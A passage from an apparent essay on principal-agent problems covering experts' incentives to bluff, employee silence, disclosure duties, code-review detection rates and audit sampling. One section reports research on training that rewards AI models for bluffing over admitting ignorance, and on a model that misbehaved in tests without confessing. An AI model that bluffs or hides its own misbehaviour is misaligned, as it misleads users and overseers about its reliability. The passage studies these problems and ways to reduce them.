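of the surprise to ability, where σ_η² is their uncertainty about his ability and σ_ε² is the variance of luck. One more unit of effort raises next year's wage by w, so he works harder even without a bonus. If σ_η² is 4 and σ_ε² is 1, w is 0.8. Once a long record has reduced σ_η² to 0.25, w is only 0.2, so reputation motivates beginners more than veterans. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected some errors in Holmström's mathematics without changing the character of the results.

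Finding out what the principal wants takes effort, and career concerns can reduce misunderstandings by motivating that effort. A new office manager may spend an evening reading the firm's old letters to its suppliers because he wants to do well. But career concerns have this effect only if people can tell from the results whether the agent understood. A surgeon gains no reputation by asking patients what they want if they never tell her that they would have preferred another treatment.

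Holmström's agent also has nothing to admit, because he knows no more about his ability than his employers do and chooses only how hard to work. Reputation has worse effects when the agent has private information and decides whether to reveal it.

### Following the herd and avoiding advice

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations may ignore what they know and copy other managers' investments. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) restated the model in a comment on the paper, and a numerical example shows how it works.

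Two managers at different firms decide in turn whether to buy a new kind of machine. Everyone thinks it has a 60 percent chance of earning $1 million and a 40 percent chance of losing $2 million. Half of all managers are smart, and their private evidence is right 90 percent of the time. The other managers' evidence is right only 50 percent of the time. Neither manager knows which kind he is, so each expects his own evidence to be right 70 percent of the time.

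The first manager's evidence is good, which raises the chance of success to 78 percent, and he buys. The second manager's evidence is bad, which cancels out the first manager's and brings the chance back to 60 percent. At those odds, his firm would lose $200,000 on average by buying. But observers will judge him by whether his choice turns out to be right, and buying is right 60 percent of the time. So he buys, and his employer never hears about the bad evidence.

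Scharfstein and Stein thought that managers would herd only if smart managers made similar errors, because then a manager who was wrong along with everyone else would seem merely unlucky. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that similar errors strengthen the tendency to herd but, except in special cases, are not necessary for it.

Concern for reputation can also push people the other way. In Levy's *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (2004), decision makers contradict other people's recommendations too often, and some don't ask for advice even when it is free. This is plausibly because someone who follows advice seems to have had nothing of his own to contribute. Advisers who care only about the outcome expect decision makers to overreact against their advice, so they distort it. In an earlier working paper (2000), Levy derived similar results without assuming that the agents were competing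 for a prize.

The two models predict opposite behavior because observers can take either agreement or independence as a sign of ability. In both, the principal fails to learn something the agent knows. Even a manager who is otherwise devoted to the owner can want to look capable, which is a small conflict of interest. It doesn't cause him to misunderstand her, but it can keep her from finding out that he has misunderstood.

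### Why a competent expert bluffs

In *I Don't Know*, Backus and Little (2020) found that it is hard to get experts to admit uncertainty when they may face questions that nobody can answer, even if someone can later check their predictions. A simplified version of their argument shows why.

Suppose the owner asks an adviser whether a new supplier will still be in business in five years, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. Half of all advisers are competent, and half of such questions are answerable. A competent adviser finds the answer if the question is answerable and recognises when it isn't. An incompetent adviser never finds the answer and can't tell whether the question is answerable. Each adviser wants the owner to think him competent.

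Suppose that 50 of 100 honest advisers are competent, and that 25 of those 50 get questions that can be answered. Those 25 give the right answer. The other 25 competent advisers and all 50 incompetent ones say "I don't know", so only one in three of those who admit ignorance is competent. Because honest advisers answer only if they are competent, an adviser who invents an answer will look certain to be competent to an owner who checks nothing, which gives him a strong reason to invent one.

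Now suppose she waits five years and checks the answer. A guess has a 50 percent chance of being right, which would convince her that the adviser is competent, and a 50 percent chance of being wrong, which would expose him as incompetent. On average she would put his chance of being competent at 50 percent, which is better for him than the 33 percent he gets by admitting ignorance. A competent adviser with an unanswerable question doesn't know the answer either, so he bluffs too. When they all bluff, a right answer is weaker evidence of competence, but an adviser who guesses still gets about 47 percent on average.

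Backus and Little propose checking whether the question was answerable. For example, the owner might ask a second specialist whether anyone could have known the answer. If nobody could have, an adviser who gave one must be incompetent, because a competent adviser would have recognized that the question was unanswerable. With this check, admitting ignorance about an unanswerable question counts in an adviser's favor. The table shows how the owner would rate a competent adviser who faces such a question.

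| What the owner checks | Chance that he is competent, if he admits he does not know | Chance that he is competent, if he guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 100% |
| Whether the answer was right | 33% | 50% on average |
| Whether the question was answerable | 67% | 0% |
| Both | 50% | 0% |

The first two rows assume that the other advisers are honest. In the third row, half the incompetent advisers still guess because they hope the question was answerable. Checking both things also removes their reason to guess.

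Checking answers is sometimes enough on its own to get advisers to admit ignorance. If 90 of 100 advisers were competent, 45 of the 55 who admitted ignorance would be competent (82 percent), and nobody would gain by guessing. It is therefore easier to admit ignorance in a profession that people already respect.

When her manager asks what she meant, the owner can often make the second check herself by considering whether anyone could have worked out from her instruction that she wanted to keep the local suppliers. If not, his question shows good judgment. But she left the suppliers out because she thought he already knew about them, so she may wrongly believe that he could have worked out the answer himself and think less of him for asking.

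### What employees keep to themselves

Employees often stay silent about things they consider important. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 85 percent recalled feeling unable at least once to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively. The interviews covered all kinds of concerns, including complaints about colleagues, so they don't show how often people hide confusion about a task.

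The fear of looking incompetent may be exaggerated. Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer (2015), in *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice*, found that people avoided seeking advice because they expected to look incompetent, but observers rated those who asked as more competent than those who did not. The benefit was greater when the task was difficult and when the rater was the person asked for advice. The effect of difficulty fits Backus and Little's model, in which ignorance does less damage when a competent person might share it. The effect of being asked suggests that flattery also contributes, and an owner whose manager asks her many questions a day may feel less flattered. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had manipulated data in other papers, which she denies, so independent replications would be especially useful.

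If many agents overestimate how much asking will hurt them, a principal could get more questions just by showing that she welcomes them. Amy Edmondson's study of hospital teams, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), offers some support for this. Rates of detected medication errors differed about tenfold across the eight units she compared. They were higher in units whose nurses rated their managers and teams more highly, the opposite of what she had expected. A second researcher, who did not know these results, then observed the units and interviewed staff. In some units, nurses discussed errors openly, while in others they feared punishment and kept errors to themselves. The more open units tended to have higher rates of detected errors.

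Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably more willing to report errors, not more likely to make them. She could not prove this, because she had only eight units and no independent count of all the errors. If she is right, a hospital that rewarded the units with the fewest reported errors would be rewarding those whose staff were less willing to report them.

### Duties to speak up

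Professions also try to make candour a duty. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct require lawyers to be competent in the work they accept. A lawyer who is new to a field may take a case if he studies the field or works with someone who knows it, so he has to recognise that he needs help but doesn't have to turn the client away. Another rule requires lawyers to consult clients about how to pursue their objectives and to explain enough for them to make informed decisions. In a 2018 opinion, the association added that a lawyer must tell a current client about any material error he has made.

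American agency law imposes a similar duty on agents in general. Under section 8.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if the agent has reason to know the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties. The office manager would have to tell the owner that his plan meant ending two very old contracts if he had reason to think she would care. Without such a reason, the duty would give her little protection unless the age of the contracts was material to his work.

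It is hard to tell how much these duties change what agents admit, because disciplinary records cover complaints and leave out doubts that lawyers kept to themselves. There is better evidence about what happens after professionals disclose errors. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) studied the University of Michigan Health System before and after it began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters. Claims might have fallen anyway, but there was no sign that admitting errors caused many more lawsuits.

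Aviation regulators have gone further by protecting people who report their own mistakes. In the United States, pilots and controllers can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so people do not have to send their reports to the agency that can punish them. NASA removes the names, and the FAA waives penalties for most inadvertent violations if the person reported them within ten days.

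Denmark's experience suggests that such protection matters. In 2001 it required air traffic controllers to report incidents, but made the reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment for what they reported. Nørbjerg (2003), in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*, reported that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Controllers could also face penalties for failing to report, so we can't credit the whole increase to the protection. The increase also doesn't prove that flying became safer, though it gave investigators more incidents to learn from.

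### What training rewards

The scores an AI model earns in reinforcement learning affect it much as the wish to impress future employers affects people. If bluffing scores better than admitting ignorance, training produces more bluffing, whether or not the model wants to look competent.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests reward bluffing. They typically give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10 percent sure gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and can't lose any. Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how misleading this scoring can be. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini was right 24 percent of the time, wrong 75 percent, and declined to answer 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22 percent of the time, wrong 26 percent, and declined 52 percent. Accuracy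 alone ranks o4-mini higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with a chance p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, and the two models would score −51 and −4 per 100 questions. Kalai and colleagues want established tests to adopt such penalties, because adding a few separate tests of honesty would leave most of the incentive to guess in place. Here, reputation does play its usual part, since developers compete on those tests and a developer whose model admitted ignorance more often could fall in the rankings.

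In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) trained a model to state its confidence along with its answer. They gave it one point for a correct answer, then subtracted the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model with a chance p of being right does best by reporting exactly p, which scores p² on average, so it gains both by choosing the answer most likely to be right and by reporting its chances honestly. On a set of factual questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 with ordinary training and 0.03 with theirs, while accuracy barely changed. The improvement was smaller on questions unlike those used in training.

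Backus and Little's check is also easier to make in training than in a firm, because developers can write questions that they know have no answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song et al., 2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics could cut the rate at which models declined unanswerable problems by more than 80 percent. Making 10 percent of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the models' tendency to decline such problems, with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones. Trinh and colleagues' 2026 experiment similarly rewarded a model for questions that found gaps in its instructions.

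The effect of ordinary training seems fairly general. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions that were unanswerable, underspecified or based on false premises. Training models to reason at length made them 24 percent worse on average at recognising when not to answer. Of these questions, the underspecified ones are most like vague instructions, so more capable agents won't necessarily be more candid about what they have not understood.

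OpenAI has tried something like the aviation system. Joglekar and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it had complied with its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and nothing in it could lower the score of the original answer. In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. Training made its confessions only modestly more honest, though, and many of the missed confessions occurred because the model did not recognize its own misbehavior.

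## How many errors do code reviewers catch?

An agent can't admit to a mistake it hasn't noticed, so principals often have someone else check the work. In code review, one or more programmers read a colleague's change to a program before it goes into use. The most useful measure of a check like this is its detection rate, the share of errors that reviewers find. Researchers have tried to measure it for decades.

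### Two things to check

Suppose the owner of the small firm pays for a program that will choose her suppliers. The programmer talks to her and writes a specification, a document stating what the program must do. The specification requires the program to invite bids for every part each year and accept the lowest, counting freight. A reviewer who compares the code with this document may discover that the program leaves out freight. He will find nothing wrong with the part that drops her two local suppliers, because that part follows the specification.

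To catch that mistake, someone has to ask whether the specification describes what the owner wanted. Software engineers call this validation, as distinct from verification, which is checking the work against the specification. Reading the code more carefully won't reveal the mistake, since neither the code nor the specification mentions the local suppliers.

Suppose a program contains 20 errors. In 16 of them the code departs from the specification, and in the other four it follows a specification that misstates what the owner wants. If reviewers find 75 percent of the departures and none of the specification errors, they remove 12 errors. They will think they have caught 75 percent of the errors, but they have caught 60 percent. Specification errors were a fifth of the total before the review and are half of those that remain.

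An organisation can also have people review the specification. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, write that these reviews often involve more people than code reviews, because there is no earlier specification to compare the requirements with. The reviewers need to include someone who knows what the client wants. The owner could fill this role without reading any code if the programmer showed her a list of the contracts the program would end this year.

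### Where the figure of 50 to 90 percent comes from

Writers on software often say that formal inspections find 50 to 90 percent of defects. A formal inspection, a method Michael Fagan described in 1976, is a structured code review. Reviewers usually read the code separately, then meet to agree on a list of defects for the author to fix.

Laitenberger and colleagues repeat the range, but attribute it to earlier writing, including Gilb and Graham's book on inspection. Other figures have spread in the same way. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, cite Boehm and Basili for the claim that reviews catch 60 percent of defects. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* cites a different book that Boehm co-wrote, and says that review finds an "additional" 60 percent for 15 percent more time. Repeating these figures adds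 no evidence, so their reliability depends on the original counts.

Those counts are hard to make because nobody knows how many defects a real program contains. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, considered three ways around the problem. The simplest was to count the defects found per thousand lines. This allows a fair comparison of two review methods if researchers assign the code to them at random, but it does not give a detection rate.

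Another was to wait and count the defects that later turned up in testing and use. That takes a long time and still misses some. Porter and colleagues added that it can be very hard to tell whether a later defect came from a mistake in implementing the original requirements or from a later request by the customer. Many misunderstandings could go uncounted as a result. If the owner asks for her local suppliers back, the programmer may well record her request as a new feature rather than a defect.

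The remaining method, capture-recapture, estimates the total from the overlap between two reviewers. If one finds a defects, the other finds b, and m of them are on both lists, the total is roughly

N ≈ ab / m

With a = 6, b = 5 and m = 3, the estimate is 10 defects, and the reviewers have found eight of them. Porter and colleagues could not use this method, partly because their reviewers often found no defects in common, and the formula gives no answer when m is zero.

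Laitenberger and colleagues avoided the problem by using code with planted defects. They studied 60 professional developers at the German company Bosch Telecom, in three runs of 20. For each run, an experienced developer added typical errors to working code, and each piece ended up with 8 to 16 known defects. The developers read the code alone, and the researchers then combined the findings of each pair. On average, pairs found 58 to 78 percent of the defects, depending on the run and on how they were told to read the code.

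This is good evidence that two people can reach the middle of the range under favourable conditions. The developers had no time limit, and each spent about two to three hours on a few hundred lines of code. They were taking a training course on inspection, so they presumably expected to find errors. The researchers also treated the specification as free of defects, so the rate covers only verification.

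### More reviewers or better methods

Porter and colleagues ran their experiment on a real project at the American company Lucent, where developers were building a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Over 18 months, they randomly assigned each of 88 code inspections to one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers. They reported that neither the size nor the number of teams significantly affected how many defects reviewers found.

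However, in their detailed results, teams of two found as many defects as teams of four, and both did better than a single reviewer. The researchers stopped using single reviewers after seven inspections because they were so ineffective. Splitting four reviewers into two teams of two made no difference.

It is surprising that four did no better than two. If each reviewer independently has a chance q of finding a defect, the chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it is

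1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.4, one reviewer would find 40 percent of the defects, two would find 64 percent and four would find 87 percent. Porter and colleagues suggest that meetings cancelled out some of the benefit. Larger teams rejected more of the problems that individual members had raised, and some of those may have been real. Only 13 inspections had four reviewers, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Still, a principal can't assume that doubling the number of reviewers will greatly reduce the remaining errors.

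Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) analysed the same Lucent inspections in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*. They found that the number of defects depended much more on who reviewed the code, who had written it and which piece of code it was than on the number of reviewers or teams. They concluded that organisations would gain more from better ways of finding defects than from rearranging the inspection process.

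The Bosch experiment supports this conclusion. Each developer reviewed one piece of code with a checklist of 27 questions and another with a more active method. In the active method, one member of each pair wrote down what each part of the code did and compared it with the specification, while the other made up test cases and worked through them by hand. Across the three runs combined, pairs found more defects with the active method, although the difference in one run could have been due to chance.

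### Flaws that reviewers were not looking for

Studies of security flaws show that how many errors reviewers catch depends heavily on what they have in mind. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) examined manual security reviews of web applications that contained SQL injection flaws. A program has this flaw if it inserts whatever a user types into a database command, which lets an attacker type part of a command and have the database run it. Later researchers summarise the study as showing that the reviews were not very effective.

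Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers did not mention security. Of the 80 people who reviewed code with an SQL injection flaw, 52 (65 percent) found it.

The code given to the other 66 reviewers had a less familiar flaw. It let employees buy extra days of holiday but never checked that the number of days was positive. An employee who "bought" minus five days would receive money instead of paying it. Only 14 of the 66 (21 percent) noticed the flaw.

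Both flaws arise because the program accepts what users type without checking it properly. But textbooks describe SQL injection, and a developer can recognise the pattern in the code. To notice the problem with negative days, a reviewer has to imagine an odd request and ask whether the employer would want the program to accept it. That is closer to the thinking needed to notice that the owner might object to losing her suppliers.

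The researchers then told participants that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what it was, and let them look again. Of the 80 people who had missed their flaw the first time, 60 missed it again. A warning helps people who could recognise the flaw but weren't looking for it, and many of these reviewers apparently could not recognise it.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of instructions given before the review in *Less is More*. They randomly divided 150 people, again mostly developers, into four groups. All reviewed the same code change, which wrote sensitive personal data into an error log and protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

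| Instructions | Found the data leak | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 3% (1 of 33) | 21% (7 of 33) |
| Look for security problems | 46% (19 of 41) | 61% (25 of 41) |
| Look for security problems, with a general checklist | 46% (16 of 35) | 57% (20 of 35) |
| Look for security problems, with a checklist tailored to the change | 46% (19 of 41) | 68% (28 of 41) |

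Braz and colleagues report that reviewers who were told to look for security problems had eight times the odds of finding a flaw. Odds are the number of reviewers who succeeded for each one who failed. The share who found at least one of the flaws roughly tripled, from about 24 percent to 72 percent, which is still a very large effect for a single instruction that takes almost no effort to give.

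The checklists did not significantly improve on the instruction. But with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 30 percentage points or more, so a checklist might still help a little. Even with the tailored checklist, which included items about the two flaws, more than half the reviewers missed the data leak.

Some reviewers who had no instructions explained why they missed the flaws. One had focused on how readable and well organised the code was. Another knew little about cryptography and assumed that someone else would assess the security separately. If everyone in an organisation assumes this, its code could go through several reviews without anyone checking for security flaws.

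These results suggest that a principal should tell reviewers to look for misunderstandings, not just ask them to review the work. This instruction might help less than telling them to look for security flaws, because developers already know many typical security flaws to check for but have no similar list of things an owner might have forgotten to mention. A more specific instruction, such as "look for anything the program would do that a long-standing supplier would resent", would probably work better, but the owner could write it only if she already suspected the problem.

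### Why the share of comments about defects is not a detection rate

Mäntylä and Lassenius studied nine code reviews in industry and 23 by students, in which reviewers found 759 defects altogether. About 75 percent of these did not affect what the software visibly did, but fixing them made the code easier to understand and change.

In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), a short paper based on experience at Microsoft, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford report that only about 15 percent of reviewers' comments point to a possible defect and at least half concern how easy the code will be to maintain. They do not describe how they collected or classified the comments.

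Neither figure measures how many defects the reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers write 100 comments, and 15 of them each identify a different defect. The share of comments about defects is 15 percent whether the code contained 15 defects or 150, but the detection rate is 100 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second. Writing more comments about style would lower the share even if the reviewers found the same defects.

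Entropic Thoughts makes the same objection to the Microsoft paper and adds that many reviews can turn up a defect even if only a small share of comments point to one. If every review has four comments and each comment has a 15 percent chance of pointing to a possible defect, nearly half of the reviews will point to at least one.

The number of errors found also depends on what counts as a defect. Mäntylä and Lassenius counted anything that the review team agreed was a departure from quality, including a confusing name. At Lucent, Porter and colleagues counted only problems that affected how the program worked, which were 18 percent of the issues recorded in the meetings. Another 60 percent concerned style or maintenance, and 22 percent needed no change. Style and maintenance therefore accounted for about 77 percent of the issues that needed a change, close to the figure that Mäntylä and Lassenius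 found.

Studies of comments are more useful for learning what reviewers pay attention to. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) examined 135,560 review comments from OpenSSL and PHP, two large open-source projects. Reviewers raised security concerns in 35 of the 40 categories of coding weakness the researchers considered. This shows that reviewers on such projects can think of a wide range of problems, but not how often they overlook them, and a category counts even if reviewers mentioned it only a few times.

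Code reviewers spend much of their effort on qualities they can judge from the code alone. For example, a reviewer can see that a name is confusing without knowing anything about the client. Such comments are often worthwhile, since confusing code makes later mistakes more likely. But a long list of them may lead the client to overestimate how thoroughly someone has checked whether the program does what the client wanted.

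### Reading speed, size and order

Reviewers have to read slowly to understand what code does. Entropic Thoughts cites a 2010 book's estimate that, in the first hour of reviewing each day, a person finds about one defect every ten minutes if they read fewer than about 50 lines per ten minutes, or 300 lines an hour. Developers at Lucent generally kept to 300 lines over no more than two hours, and those in the Bosch experiment averaged roughly 260 lines an hour.

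The number of defects a reviewer finds per hour depends on how many the code contains, so one defect every ten minutes is not a detection rate either. Someone who reads 300 lines an hour and finds six defects must be reading code with at least 20 defects per thousand lines. The inspections at Lucent found a median of 12 per thousand. A principal who judged reviewers by defects found per hour would therefore reward those who happened to receive the worst code.

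Large changes are harder to review well. Czerwonka and colleagues report that the share of comments the code's author finds useful falls as a review includes more files, and that the fall becomes noticeable at about 20 files. They also found that authors considered 33 percent of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the program, but about 67 percent by the third time the reviewer worked on it. Authors can judge only the comments they receive, so these figures don't measure how many errors the reviewers missed. But a reviewer who makes fewer useful comments probably also understands less of the code.

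If attention fades during a long review, the order of the files should matter too. Many review tools list files alphabetically, so a reviewer may be tired by the time he reaches an error in a file near the end of the alphabet. To reduce this risk, a team could put the riskiest files first, or give two reviewers the same files in opposite orders. The second method would also show how much order matters, because the team could compare how often each reviewer found the errors near the end of his own list.

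Developers spend about six hours a week reviewing other people's code, according to research that Czerwonka and colleagues cite. At 300 lines an hour, they can review 1,800 lines a week. An AI agent can write that many in minutes. A reviewer who tries to keep up by reading ten times as fast will probably understand much less of the code, but will still approve or reject every change.

### Reviewing code that an AI agent wrote

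The experiments at Lucent and Bosch took place in the 1990s, when human programmers wrote all the code. The detection rates from these experiments apply to AI-written code only if it contains similar errors and reviewers read it the same way, and both assumptions are doubtful.

AI agents often produce tidy code with sensible names and clear explanations. This could give reviewers more time to check what the code does, because they would have less to say about style. But it could also make them less careful. Reviewers may slow down when they see messy code, because it's a sign that its author may not have been paying attention. An agent can write equally neat code whether or not it has understood what the client wanted, so reviewers can infer little about its understanding from how neat the code is.

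Reviewers also lose what they know about the author when an AI agent writes the code. Someone who has worked with a colleague for years may know that she is excellent with databases but careless with dates, and can use that to decide where to look. The Lucent data show that it matters who wrote the code. A reviewer could build up similar knowledge of an AI agent, but a new version of the underlying model might make different mistakes.

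A fair experiment would have to separate the effect of polish from the effect of believing that an AI agent wrote the code. Researchers could prepare a plain version and a polished version of one program, with the same errors planted in both. They would tell half the reviewers of each version that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI agent did. If reviewers found fewer errors in the polished version regardless of what they were told, polish would be making them less careful. If they found fewer errors only when told that an AI agent wrote the code, the problem would be misplaced trust in AI.

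Such an experiment needs many participants. Suppose reviewers find a planted error 60 percent of the time in plain code and 45 percent in polished code. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 170 reviewers for each version, roughly four times as many as Braz and colleagues had in each group. A smaller study that found no difference would be weak evidence that polish is harmless.

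The planted errors should include misunderstandings as well as ordinary bugs, because AI agents can make misunderstandings harder to find. An agent often turns a short request into a detailed plan, writes code to fit the plan, and then writes tests to confirm that the code works. If it misread the request, the plan, code and tests will all contain the same mistake, so a reviewer who compares them with each other will find no discrepancy. For example, the owner's agent might plan to accept the lowest bid, write code that does so, and test that the code always picks the cheapest supplier.

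To notice the misunderstanding, the reviewer has to check the owner's original request or, better, ask the owner. Researchers could test how much this helps by giving some reviewers only the agent's plan, others the original request as well, and a third group ten minutes with the client. The client would have several wishes that the agent had overlooked, but would mention them only if asked. The third group would probably find the most misunderstandings, but only if its members asked what the client wanted instead of how the code should work.

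## What can auditors learn from checking a sample?

When an agent does more work than anyone can review, the principal can have someone check part of it. Financial auditors routinely examine some of a company's transactions and use what they find to judge the rest. How much they learn depends on how common the errors are, how many items they check, and whether they recognise an error when they see one.

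### The chance of finding an error

Suppose a share p of the office manager's purchasing decisions went against the owner's wishes, and an auditor picks n decisions at random to check. Each one has a chance 1 − p of being fine. The chance that all n are fine is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the decisions are wrong and an auditor checks 59 at random, there is a 95 percent chance that the sample contains at least one wrong decision. If only one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the chance falls to about 6 percent.

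He may also look straight at an error and see nothing wrong. If he recognises a share d of the errors he examines, the chance that he finds at least one is

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

An auditor who recognises half the errors has a 78 percent chance of finding one in the first case, not 95 percent.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Chance of finding an error in 59 decisions, if he recognises all errors | The same, if he recognises half | Sample needed for a 95% chance, if he recognises all errors | The same, if he recognises half |
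|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 78% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 45% | 26% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 3% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

These figures assume that the manager made a very large number of decisions. If he made only 1,000 and one was wrong, the auditor would have to check 950 of them for a 95 percent chance of finding the wrong one.

American auditors of public companies follow standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress set up to oversee them. The PCAOB's current standard on sampling, *AS 2315*, includes an example close to the first row of the table. If an auditor can tolerate an error rate of 5 percent and finds no errors in 60 items, he may conclude that the true rate is acceptably unlikely to be higher. He may not conclude this if he finds two or more. Errors may therefore remain after a clean sample, and if he recognises only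 half of the errors he sees, the sample rules out only rates above about 10 percent.

### Rare and costly errors

Suppose the manager signs 1,000 contracts worth $10 million in total. Ten are worth $500,000 each, and the other 990 are worth about $5,000 each. If the auditor picks 60 at random, each contract has a 6 percent chance of being checked, so he will probably miss a disastrous mistake in one of the large ones.

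Under AS 2315, auditors should individually examine any item for which they can't justify relying on a sample. This may include any item large enough that an error in it could by itself reach the total misstatement they will tolerate. They can sort the remaining items into groups of similar items and sample each group, or give larger items a greater chance of selection. Here, the auditor could check all ten large contracts and 50 of the others. He would still read 60 contracts, but would be sure of covering half the money.

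He could also select contracts by size, imagining all ten million dollars in a row, picking every 166,667th, and checking the contracts they belong to. Every $500,000 contract includes at least two of the chosen dollars, so he is certain to check it, while a $5,000 contract has a 3 percent chance of including one.

Both methods work if the costliest errors are in the largest contracts. But the owner's two local suppliers may have had small contracts, which an auditor who selects by size is less likely to check. To catch mistakes in those contracts, the owner would need a rule like the one about asking before ending any contract more than ten years old.

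The auditor's findings also depend on which list he samples. The manager ended the local suppliers' contracts, so a sample of this year's contracts would miss them. AS 2315 covers a similar problem in accounts, where an auditor can't find missing entries by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, for example, he might start from the company's shipping documents. The owner's auditor could start from last year's list of suppliers and ask what became of each one.

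When auditors find an error, the standard also requires them to consider its cause, including whether it came from carelessness or from misunderstood instructions. A misunderstanding tends to recur wherever the same instruction applies, so an auditor who finds one example has a good idea of where to look for others. Finding a careless slip gives less guidance, because other slips could be anywhere.

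### What inspectors find when they check auditors

The PCAOB also inspects audit firms by examining some of their completed audits. Its best-known measure is the share of these audits in which the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it. This share was 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023 at the Big Four, which audit about 80 percent of the US stock market by value. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the later figures for each firm.

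| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Inspectors looked at 64 audits at each of these firms in 2025. At BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms, they found serious gaps in about a third of the audits they inspected.

These percentages don't measure how many companies published wrong accounts. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six firms in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That is reassuring, but the PCAOB explains that its inspectors often can't tell whether accounts are wrong, because they see the auditor's files and not the company's books. The accounts may also be right despite a poor audit because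 the company's accountants did their work properly, in which case the audit contributed little.

The percentages also don't describe a typical audit. The PCAOB picks some audits at random and others because they seem risky, then concentrates on the more complex or error-prone parts of each. The true rate across all audits could well be lower, and the percentages could change if inspectors changed how they choose what to review, even if auditors worked as before.

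People disagree about why the rate fell to 8 percent. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, September 2026) argues that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises it, had replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14 to 17 percent. The four reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date. The author suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

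The author estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that luck alone explains the fall, but that doesn't show whether the cause was better audits, an easier selection or more lenient inspectors.

The profession says the audits improved. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and talent. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) linked the previous year's fall to more in-person work, more training for junior staff and closer supervision. The CAQ also sees meaningful progress, but warns that results may not be comparable from year to year, which would make the fall weaker evidence of progress.

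Results from other countries partly support the sceptics. *Global Audit Regulators Report Slight Rise in Inspection Findings in 2025 Survey* (Ho, 2026) describes a survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions, including the United States. The regulators found similar gaps in 292 of 836 audits (35 percent) by firms in the six largest international networks, up from 34 percent a year earlier and 26 percent in 2022. Audit sampling was among the areas where they found problems most often. The firms in each network differ from country to country, so American auditors may have improved while others did not, but the survey shows no sign of improvement across the profession.

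The dispute may be hard to settle with later figures. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that the PCAOB plans to inspect firms' overall quality control systems instead of looking for deficiencies in particular audits.

The owner would face the same uncertainty if her auditor reported fewer errors every year. Her manager might be improving, or the auditor might be getting less strict. She could find out by having someone else recheck a few of the same files, or by adding to the auditor's sample some contracts she already knows are wrong.

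### Who discovers fraud first

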